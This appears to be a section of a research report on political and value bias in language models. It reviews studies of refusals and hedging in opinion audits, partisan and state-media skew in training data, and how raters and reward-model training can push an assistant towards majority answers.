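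Refusals don't always make a model look more moderate. A model that declined only when its answer would have pleased conservatives would look more liberal than it is. The effect depends on whether the questions a model refuses differ from those it answers, which an overall refusal rate doesn't show. Even a 1% refusal rate could determine which group the model appears closest to, if the leading groups are a few thousandths apart and the refusals fall on the questions that divide them most.

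### Forcing models to choose

Some tests leave no room for hedging, such as the Political Compass, which offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when they could reply freely than when they had to pick one of the four. *IssueBench*, which Röttger also led, addressed this problem by testing models on writing tasks instead.

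Another approach is to measure avoidance and political lean separately. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, asked six models to respond freely to 105 statements about economic and social policy. Another model sorted each response into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". ChatGPT 3.5 avoided answering 92.55% of the time, and Meta's small Llama 3.2-1B model did so 55.02% of the time. The other four were versions of these two that the researchers had trained further on liberal or conservative material, and they avoided answering between 0.42% and 12.56% of the time.

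Wachter and colleagues then measured the lean of the remaining answers. Both unaltered models fell between their liberal and conservative versions, and the researchers concluded that such models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies had claimed. That conclusion goes too far, because the range between two models deliberately trained to be partisan is wide enough that a mainstream Democrat might also fall within it. The result for ChatGPT also rests on the roughly one in 13 responses in which it took a position. Still, the researchers were right to measure avoidance and lean separately, because a single score would have hidden how rarely ChatGPT took a position.

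More recent models also often avoid choosing. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values from a list of 16 that included truthfulness, privacy and justice. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases.

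Opinion surveys would probably produce lower rates of neutral answers, because many of their questions describe a specific policy, whereas "it depends" is the sensible answer when a model is asked without any context whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. The study still shows that a forced choice can turn a neutral answer into an apparent preference. Khan and colleagues saw the same effect with GPT-4o, which chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when given that option.

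Mahajan and colleagues also gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas in which the same values conflict, and compared the ranking of values implied by these choices with the ranking from the abstract questions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when all choices were forced. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral on the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. The forced choices in the dilemmas therefore weren't just noise, since they matched the preferences the model expressed when it could stay neutral. The low correlation came largely from abstract comparisons on which the model had no firm preference.

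When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near or below zero for many models. Too few choices remained to give a reliable ranking. Allowing hedging in an audit avoids inventing opinions, but it can likewise leave too few answers to identify a closest group.

### What "don't know" means

Survey researchers have long known that a person who picks a middle answer may favour the status quo, be torn between the two sides, have no opinion or prefer not to reveal one. Wachter and colleagues therefore argue that offering a middle option is not the same as letting a respondent decline to answer.

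One way to separate these meanings is to change the answer options and see how responses change. When a scale has a middle option but no "don't know", many people without a stance pick the middle. If the survey adds "don't know", some of them choose that instead. If it removes the middle option, people who would have chosen it tend to pick a mild answer, such as "increased somewhat" instead of "increased a great deal". So at least some of the people who pick the middle of a typical scale are not committed to that position.

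In an influential 1991 paper, the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that people take shortcuts when a question is hard for them or when they have little motivation to think about it. Saying "don't know" is one shortcut, so it should be more common among people with less education or less interest in the subject. But people who know exactly what they think may also avoid a sensitive question. In the European Social Survey, 14.9% of respondents didn't place themselves between left and right, and 13.2% didn't answer the question about exaggerated harassment claims. Most of the first group may not think in terms of left and right, while many of the second may have preferred to keep their opinion to themselves.

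Both of these questions were among the eight that Wightman and colleagues dropped. Four of the eight were also among those that people most often left unanswered, but models and people may have avoided them for quite different reasons. A model may hedge because its developer's written rules require it to present several sides, or because raters preferred balanced responses. It could then hedge on a topic even when the training text is full of firm opinions about that topic and the model would give a definite answer if the prompt assigned it a role.

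There is some evidence that hedging in models doesn't work like uncertainty in people. People who are unsure of their opinions are more affected by changes to a question than people who are confident. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in nine models, measuring uncertainty as the entropy of 50 sampled answers. Uncertainty was unrelated to how much the answers shifted in seven of the models and only weakly related in the other two.

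Removing the middle option pushed most of their post-trained models towards mild answers, and more strongly than it pushed the base models. People respond similarly, but the shift may show only that post-training makes models prefer mild options. The models also date from 2023, and entropy is a poor measure of hedging, because a model that answers "it depends" 50 times out of 50 has an entropy of zero and would count as completely certain.

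No published study seems to have tested directly whether hedging models resemble people who are unsure of their opinions. The usual audits are badly suited to testing this because they leave out the relevant answers. OpinionQA excludes refusals from its scores, and Wightman and colleagues did not count respondents' missing answers. A better test would use a survey that offers "don't know" and asks people how sure they are. The auditor could compare a model's hedges with the answers of people who often say "don't know", people who are firmly in the centre, and people with strong views on both sides. If the model hedged on the same questions as the unsure people but answered other questions unlike the firm centrists, calling it "closest to moderates" would be misleading.

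The little indirect evidence available suggests that models don't resemble people without opinions. In the European audit, models were closer on average to respondents with more interest in politics than to those with less, especially those with none. But people who are interested in politics can still be unsure of their views, and the audit had already dropped some of the questions on which models and respondents were most likely to withhold an opinion.

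## How the make-up of the training data can favour one group

Researchers often blame the training text for the Democratic lean of post-trained models. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed several models on the Political Compass and found all of them on the economic left and the libertarian side. It calls the data the likely cause because the models hardly differed, which might mean that they learned from similar text. But similar raters or similar rules could also explain why the models were so alike.

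### From a population to a probability

Suppose a town has 1,000 renters and 1,000 homeowners. Of the renters, 80% support rent control, as do 30% of the homeowners, so 55% of the town supports it. The renters write 3,000 posts about it and the homeowners write 1,000, and each group's posts support rent control in the same proportion as its members do. A developer collects all the posts and runs a filter meant to remove badly formatted pages. Because the two groups use different websites, the filter keeps 60% of the renters' posts and 40% of the homeowners'.

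| | Renters' share | Share in favour of rent control |
|---|---|---|
| People in the town | 50% | 55% |
| Posts about rent control | 75% | 67.5% |
| Posts that pass the filter | 82% | 71% |

During training, a base model pays a penalty when it gives the actual continuation of a text a low probability. If a share *s* of the posts argue for rent control and the model gives that continuation a probability *q*, its average penalty is

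−*s* log *q* − (1 − *s*) log(1 − *q*)

which is smallest when *q* equals *s*. Training therefore pushes the model towards 71%, 16 points above the real level of support. Nobody in the town changed their mind, and the developer needn't have had any opinion about rent.

A real model predicts each word from all the text before it, so there is no single *s*. If a post opens with a complaint about a landlord, support for rent control becomes more probable later in the post. A survey question with lettered options looks more like a page from a polling report than like a post, so the model's answer may depend mostly on the small part of the training text that resembles the question. Overall shares are therefore only a rough guide to how a model will answer a survey.

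### Who wrote the text and which views it contains

Renters wrote 82% of the posts that passed the filter, but only 71% of those posts favour rent control. Anyone studying whose opinions a model learned has to decide which figure matters. Survey audits measure neither, because they cover only the model's answers.

A group's share of the training text can be much larger than its share of the authors or websites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that also appear in news articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching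 documents came from a known government or news website. Much of the rest was presumably posted by other people, so a count of authors or websites would have missed most of the state's share.

### What open training data contain

Most companies don't disclose their training data, but a few developers do. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of three open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose these models because the pretraining data (the text used to build the base model) don't overlap. For OLMo 3 they could also study two post-training datasets, one of example answers and one that pairs better answers with worse ones. They left out code, mathematics and non-English text.

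Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label was used. The neutral category includes both apolitical and centrist text.

| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left for each right |
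|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining, OLMo 3 | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Paired answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

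Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset studied, though around 95% of the pretraining documents lean neither way. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated, are more lopsided than the two OLMo 3 pretraining sets. This is some evidence against the idea that filtering creates the skew, at least in these datasets. However, these figures are counts of documents, and a model trains on every word, so a long report affects training more than a short post.

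The classifiers also make mistakes. In tests on human-labelled news articles, they correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often classified the rest as neutral. Ceron and colleagues point out that the real share of left-leaning text may therefore be higher than they report.

The paper gives too little attention to the opposite error, which is labelling neutral documents as left- or right-leaning. When about 94% of a dataset is neutral, even a low error rate on neutral documents produces many false labels. If the classifiers wrongly labelled fewer than 2% of the neutral documents in Dolma 3 as left-leaning, and none as right-leaning, that would be enough to create the whole gap. A second test, on documents from Dolma itself, could not detect this error because it included only documents with a clear lean. In the test on news articles, the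 classifiers labelled 14% of the neutral ones as left- or right-leaning. But most neutral web pages are much easier to classify than news, because they contain casual conversation, programming or medical research, and there is no reason to think that every mistake would favour the left-leaning label. The skew is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

As a check, the researchers counted documents from 94 popular American news outlets. In the three pretraining datasets that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of the documents from outlets with a known lean. The researchers call this estimate classifier-free, but according to the paper's appendix, they included only documents that the classifiers had marked as left or right. Also, 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, count as left-leaning. The check therefore shows that web collections include left- and right-leaning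 big news sites roughly in proportion to their numbers. It is little evidence of the lean of blogs, forums and other sources.

### The correlation with the models' answers

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including the welfare state, environmental protection, migration, and law and order. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. A dataset's stance is

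(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

so it runs from −1 to 1. The Pile has 2,697 documents in favour of a "liberal society" (civil rights, gender equality and the like) and 887 against, which gives 0.51. On restricting migration it has 459 for and 533 against, which gives −0.07.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They combined six versions of each statement, including a negated and a reversed one, with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to every combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

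| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2, base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia, base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |
| OLMo 3 after training on example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after training on paired answers | Paired answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

The correlation averaged 0.88 across all tested pairs. It was already strong in two of the three base models. Pythia, the exception, gave many invalid answers and had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues.

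These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each rests on only eight points. Four of the eight policies are left-wing and four are right-wing. A respondent who had read none of this text but took the left-wing side as firmly as possible on every issue would have a stance of 1 on the left-wing policies and −1 on the right-wing ones. Calculated from the paper's counts, those stances would correlate at 0.90 with the Pile and 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly above Falcon 2's correlation with the data it was trained on. A high correlation on these issues shows little more than that the model and the text both lean left.

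The correlations also can't link a model to its own training data in particular, because the four pretraining datasets match one another so closely (0.96 on average) that a model trained on one would correlate with all of them. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the models in proportion.

The base models are still better evidence for the data explanation than the correlations are. Base models are trained without human ratings or written rules, so if their answers lean left, the lean must come from the training text or from how the researchers obtained the answers. The negated and reversed statements make the second possibility less likely, because a model that agreed with everything would often contradict itself. But base models follow instructions poorly and their stances were weak, so the evidence is not conclusive.

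The earlier results for base models fit less well with the idea that internet text leans left. Santurkar and colleagues found that all four base models they tested were closest to moderates. Those models learned from other datasets, and a model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will tend to match moderates whatever its training text contains. Even so, a skew in the data doesn't have to appear as closeness to liberals on a survey.

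### Closer to the text than to any group

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, made a comparison with more questions, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on which a survey had asked Americans for their opinion. One case was about whether states could ban religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats sided with the Court against the ban. For each case, the researchers used keywords to retrieve documents from five open datasets and had Llama 3 70B score how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. They then compared the average scores with the answers of eight models.

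The responses of two versions of OLMo correlated with the opinions in Dolma, their training data, at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the opinions of the public, Democrats or Republicans. If this pattern holds more widely, the group closest to a model in a survey audit may only be the one whose opinions happen to resemble its training data.

It can be hard to tell whether a model's answers are closer to its training data or to a group's opinions. Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an open approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democrats' opinions. Both correlations come from the same 32 questions, and Democrats' opinions may themselves resemble the text, so Xu and colleagues used a test designed for overlapping correlations. They found no significant difference. An auditor therefore couldn't conclude from the higher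 number that the model was closer to its training data than to Democrats.

The study has two weaknesses. GPT-4o, whose training data is not public, also correlated more strongly with three of the datasets than with the human groups. Here too, agreement with a dataset is not a sign that a model learned from it. The second weakness is that Llama 3 70B judged the documents and was also one of the models tested. If its judgements of ambiguous documents reflect its own leaning, it will seem to agree with those documents.

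### Experiments that change the data

Unlike a correlation, an experiment that trains the same model on different text can show whether the text causes the model's answers to change. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on six collections of similar size. These were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, each from news sites and from Reddit. They placed the models on the Political Compass before and after this training.

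Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The largest highlighted shift was in RoBERTa, which moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social scale from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. Training RoBERTa for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push it to the extremes.

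The political label on a collection of text only roughly describes the content a model learns from, and it did not always predict which way the model moved. Feng and colleagues also split the collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. RoBERTa ended up further to the left on economics when trained on right-leaning Reddit posts from after that date than when trained on earlier ones. They suspect that anti-establishment feeling about the economy in those communities explains this.

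"From Pretraining Data to Political Biases" reports that BERT and related models were more socially conservative than the GPT models. It suggests that older books shaped the BERT models and more liberal web text shaped the GPT models. This explanation is a guess, because the two families also differ in design.

Waight and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment with Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese. They trained copies of it further on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web text that contained neither. All the copies then had the same kind of English post-training. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions more favourably to the government than the original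 model did almost 80% of the time.

All three training sets made the answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The scripted articles had the largest effect, even compared with news about the same events. That comparison isolates the effect of the scripts' content better than comparing finished models could. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, the copy trained on other state-controlled news described a hybrid system, and the copy trained on scripted news said no.

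The size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The copies were trained on the scripted articles last and in one block, with nothing to contradict them, whereas in ordinary pretraining such articles are scattered among billions of other documents. The evidence for commercial models is only indirect. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports an audit in which GPT-5.5 answered political questions about 38 countries, in English and in each country's own language. The less free a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to those in power than the English answer. This fits the data explanation, but countries with and without a free press differ in many other ways.

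### Swapping the tuning data

These experiments show that text can change a model's behaviour, but not how much of a finished assistant's behaviour comes from pretraining. The cleanest way to separate the two stages would be to train every base model on every set of post-training data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the sets of instructions and answers that developers had used to tune each of them. They trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, because chance can alter the result.

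The researchers studied cognitive biases rather than opinions. One of their 32 tests measured anchoring. They asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, and checked whether its answer changed if they first asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. They scored each trained model on all 32 tests and checked which models had similar sets of scores.

Models built on the same base model resembled each other more than models tuned on the same data. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the groups overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.028. Both groupings are weak, and only the first was better than chance at the 5% level. The researchers also found this pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

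A political version of this experiment would be valuable, but its result could easily differ, because developers write post-training data with political questions in mind and probably give little thought to anchoring. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the training text, since OLMo-7B and T5-11B also differ in size and architecture. Doing so would require pretraining two otherwise identical models on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

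### Is a skew that nobody planned an imposition?

If an assistant's answers favour one group because of its training text, the people who wrote that text did not impose their values through the model. They were doing other things, such as arguing with a neighbour or reporting on a council meeting, mostly before the model existed. A developer that took the available text and filtered it for quality can say much the same. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* likewise distinguishes between biases that models inherit from society and restrictions that a government orders.

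A developer can add that no dataset is neutral. Left and right could get equal space or space in proportion to their voters, and the second option requires choosing a country. Using right-leaning documents 1.8 times as often would even out the totals in Dolma 3, but not the balance on each issue, because the two sides write about different things. Ceron and colleagues found more about renewable energy, housing and minority rights in left-leaning documents, and more about taxation, guns and Christianity in right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues don't argue for an equal balance, and Feng and colleagues warn that filtering political text can amount to censorship.

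Still, somebody decided what to collect. Xu and colleagues compare the engineers who choose which sources to trust with the religious authorities who settled which texts were holy. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a company's location affects the choice of training text, the languages a model supports and the moderation of its answers. Decisions that aren't about politics, such as those about formatting or languages, can still have political effects, as the filter did in the town.

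Whether a developer knows about a skew matters more than whether it intended one. A developer that releases a model before anyone has measured the skew has at worst been careless, but one that has seen the figures and releases the model anyway has chosen to accept the skew. This still differs from writing a rule in favour of one party, because the developer may have good reasons to accept the skew, such as the lack of a better dataset.

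This report's definition of value imposition includes accidental cases, but a skewed dataset alone does not meet it. The skew must also determine the answers that people with other values get without having chosen them. It hardly does so in a base model that gives one side's answer a 71% probability and the other side's 29%. An assistant that turns the same 71% into the same answer every time comes much closer to imposing values, and whether it does this depends on post-training.

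A developer that knows its training data is skewed should at least tell its users. Xu and colleagues propose datasheets that list a dataset's sources, filters and known biases, and Ceron and colleagues also favour documenting data over balancing it. Documentation would not make a model's answers fairer, but it would let outsiders check whether a lean came from the training text. It would help less in the case Waight and colleagues describe, where scripts that the Chinese state wrote for newspaper readers reached the training data through copies on other people's websites. A developer could list all of those websites accurately without knowing whose views it had collected.

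## How raters and post-training can shift a model without anyone intending it

Post-training can turn a 71% lean in the training text into the same answer every time, even if nobody intends it. Developers ask people which answers they prefer, train a program to predict those preferences, and then adjust the assistant to give answers the program rates highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its early assistant model.

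### From ratings to rewards

OpenAI first trained a base model to imitate example answers that contractors wrote. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in this training set, so they chose most of the subjects too. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt by how much the raters would like it. Finally, OpenAI trained the assistant to produce answers that score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the model it started from. Some developers get their ratings from another AI model instead, so that model's leanings replace the raters'.

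A shared taste can enter at any of these steps, or even before the first rating if a developer picks raters whose judgments match its own. OpenAI chose its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. While collecting training data, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Under either instruction, a rater deciding whether a blunt answer about religion is helpful or harmful will probably draw on her own views.

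Few of the ratings concerned opinions. Contractors marked 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for opinionated content, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. If the raters gave InstructGPT a political lean, much of it may have come indirectly, because they preferred a tone or a degree of caution that is more common on one side of politics.

### How 70 raters out of 100 get their way nearly every time

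Suppose users ask an assistant whether their city should cap rents. Answer X is in favour, answer Y is against, and 70 of 100 raters prefer X. An assistant that gave X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time would reflect the raters' disagreement, but it would please a randomly chosen rater only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always giving X would please the rater 70% of the time, so an assistant trained to please a randomly chosen rater does better by never giving Y.

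How far this goes depends on the penalty for change. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula linking the rewards *r* to the raters' choices:

share preferring X = exp(*r*X) / [exp(*r*X) + exp(*r*Y)]

For a share of 70%, X's reward has to be 0.85 higher than Y's, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the assistant that the last step aims at. Written with *c* for the weight of the penalty, it is

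new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*r* / *c*)

If the starting model gives X and Y equal probability, the new probability of X is as follows:

| Raters who prefer X | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55 of 100 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a weight of 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' split. OpenAI used a weight of 0.02 for InstructGPT. Real training may not match the last column, because it can stop well short of this ideal and a reward model only estimates what raters prefer. But training still pushes the model towards the majority's answer, even when the starting model leaned the other way. With a weight of 0.1 and 70 raters in favour, the probability of X would rise from 1% to 98%. This would help explain text-davinci-003's near-certain answers, which Santurkar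 and colleagues attribute to training on human feedback.

A reward model of this kind gives each answer a single score and doesn't record who liked it. The largest group of raters can therefore decide every disputed issue if its members agree. Suppose 60% of raters live in cities and 40% in the countryside, and the two groups disagree on ten issues. If everyone within each group agrees, optimisation pushes the assistant towards the city answer on all ten issues rather than just six. If 10% of city raters side with a united countryside, the city answer still wins with 54% of all raters, but if 20% do, its share falls to 48% and it loses. While the city raters stay united, they are what social choice theory calls a decisive coalition, although nobody gave them that role and they may be a minority of the assistant's users.

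Some raters also influence the reward model more than others. If the developer weights all comparisons equally, a contractor who completes ten times as many as a colleague has ten times the influence. Raters who see no difference between two answers can have no influence at all. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to mark ties between answers of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. If 60 of 100 raters are indifferent, 28 prefer X and 12 prefer Y, the reward model learns a 70% preference for X, although only 28 of the 100 raters preferred it.

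### Who rated InstructGPT's answers

Only 19 of InstructGPT's raters answered OpenAI's voluntary survey about themselves. Ten identified as Southeast Asian and six as White. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. Fourteen were under 35, none was 65 or over, and 17 had a degree.

The resemblance that Santurkar and colleagues noticed between these raters and the groups closest to OpenAI's post-trained models is weak evidence for three reasons. First, OpenAI had not disclosed who its production raters were. Second, the published survey results don't cover income, religion or politics, so they can't show that the raters were well-off, secular or liberal, three of the four traits Santurkar and colleagues used to describe the closest groups. Third, they compared the models with people living in the United States, whereas most of the raters came from other countries, and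 a graduate in Manila may have very different opinions from an American graduate on guns or Joe Biden.

OpenAI used different kinds of raters for different projects. The raters for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American.

Santurkar and colleagues also connect the models' low scores with people aged 65 and over to the fact that almost none of InstructGPT's raters were that old. The lack of older raters can't have created the gap, because the base models had no raters and also scored low with this age group, but it may have kept post-training from closing it.

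### Reward models with leanings nobody asked for

A reward model scores any answer, so researchers can test this step separately. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher rewards on average.

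The researchers then trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used three base models of different sizes and four collections of facts, from which they removed the little political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models still gave higher rewards to left-leaning statements, though nobody had asked for a political lean.

The left lean was strongest on labour unions, where values matter at least as much as facts, and it reversed on the death penalty. This pattern is hard to explain by saying that left-leaning statements are more often true. The researchers also used a basic model that counts short sequences of words to check whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style. A shared style could explain the lean for only one of the four collections, so the cause remains unclear.

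An unintended shift could come from the base model, since a reward model usually starts out as a language model. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The same developer had trained two of them, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, on the same ratings. On a prompt to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest rewards to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about achievement and ability higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher.

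Christian and colleagues found the same difference in pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical ratings. These preferences are between single words rather than policies, but they show that raters don't fully determine what a reward model rewards. Two companies could collect the same ratings from the same people and still push their assistants in different directions.

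Elle's results seem to contradict those of Fulay and colleagues. Elle tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions and found them closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The models were also consistently close to people with incomes under $30,000. Yet two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, appear to be among the three that Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left.

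Both results can be right. Elle turned the rewards for a question's options into an opinion distribution. If the rewards differ little, that distribution is nearly even, which makes it resemble the answers of people on low incomes, the most evenly divided income group. Part of the profile may therefore come from the scoring method. Comparing the rewards for two opposing statements avoids this problem and is closer to training, where the assistant learns to give the answer with the higher reward.

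### Seven models before and after post-training

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compares seven open models before post-training (the base versions) and after it (the chat versions). Each model is from a different developer. Three are Western (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 8B) and four are Chinese (Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, Yi 1.5 9B and GLM 4 9B).

The researchers used 79 scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. They filled in the country names from 28 pairs and asked each model to choose, as A or B, which country had acted more justifiably. In a separate prompt, they asked which had acted less justifiably. They also reversed the order of the countries and averaged the results, so a preference for one letter should cancel out.

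Bladon and Bent also used the two questions for a further check, which they call a coherence filter. A model that favours China should choose it on the first question and the other country on the second. If it chooses the same country both times, it is probably reacting to the wording. For the main analysis, they kept the 31 scenarios in which the chosen country changed between the questions for at least 70% of the combinations of model and language (English, French and Chinese). A looser cutoff of 50% kept 75 scenarios and did not change the direction of the results.

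They report preferences in log-odds, where 0 is neutral, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour, and 3 means about 20 to 1. The Chinese models' preferences for China, with English prompts, were:

| Model | Base version | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

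Qwen's base version had no clear preference, but its chat version favoured China by about 18 to 1. All three Western models shifted against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore shifted in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, and Yi was the exception.

Seven models are too few for that count to mean much. If the direction of each shift were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in 16 of the 128 possible outcomes (two-sided p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032.

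Two of the six matching shifts are also doubtful, including GLM's. Unlike the other base models, GLM's already had strong preferences between countries, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its training had included some post-training data. They exclude it from their claim that base models are nearly neutral but still count its shift among the six. Without GLM, five of six shifts match and p rises to 0.22.

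The other doubtful case is Mistral, which put little probability on the required answers, A and B. In English, its base version gave the two letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, and its chat version gave them 9%. Excluding Mistral as well leaves four matches out of five (p = 0.375). Llama 3's chat version gave the two letters 55%, which Bladon and Bent consider low but usable. The chat versions of GLM and Yi tended to begin with a line break or a bracket instead of a letter, so the researchers supplied that character and read the probabilities after it. Before this correction, Yi appeared to have moved towards China.

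For the Western models, a shift in the developer's direction means a shift away from China rather than towards the developer's own country. Mistral's developer is French, but the chat version disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it only in French (+0.45).

Qwen is the strongest case, with a very large preference for China in the forced-choice results. The preference kept its direction under three other wordings and extended to invented countries, where Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest. But it was much weaker when Qwen explained its reasoning before choosing. Qwen then tended to pick whichever country was labelled B, so China won only slightly more often than it lost, although the probabilities of the letters still favoured China (+0.84). A user reading Qwen's written verdicts might therefore not notice the preference.

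### Why the timing does not reveal the intention

Bladon and Bent's comparison shows that Qwen's preference became measurable between the base version and the chat version. Training between those versions can involve example answers, ratings and written rules, and the study can't separate their effects. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that it also can't distinguish a deliberate target from a side effect.

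A shift like Qwen's could come from a rule to take China's side. It could also come from raters in China who prefer the version of a border clash they know from the news, or from example answers by writers who grew up with that version. In the last two cases, everyone involved might think they were only making the assistant clearer and more helpful. The study's title blames "the humans", but its results are equally compatible with a deliberate slant and an unnoticed one.

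"Became measurable" is also a weaker claim than "began", because a base model may have a lean that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't exclude this. For Qwen, they can rule out the simplest version, in which post-training only makes existing preferences more extreme. That would multiply the log-odds, and no positive multiple of the base version's −0.15 gives the post-trained version's +2.91. Even from the top of the base version's uncertainty interval, +0.04, the preference would have to grow more than seventyfold.

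### Biases that come before post-training

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that much of the most persistent bias is already present after pretraining. They gave models 4,442 prompts, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and called a model biased on a prompt if it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then put each question in 30 everyday settings, such as asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. They called the bias deep if the model usually gave its original answer in these settings, and shallow otherwise.

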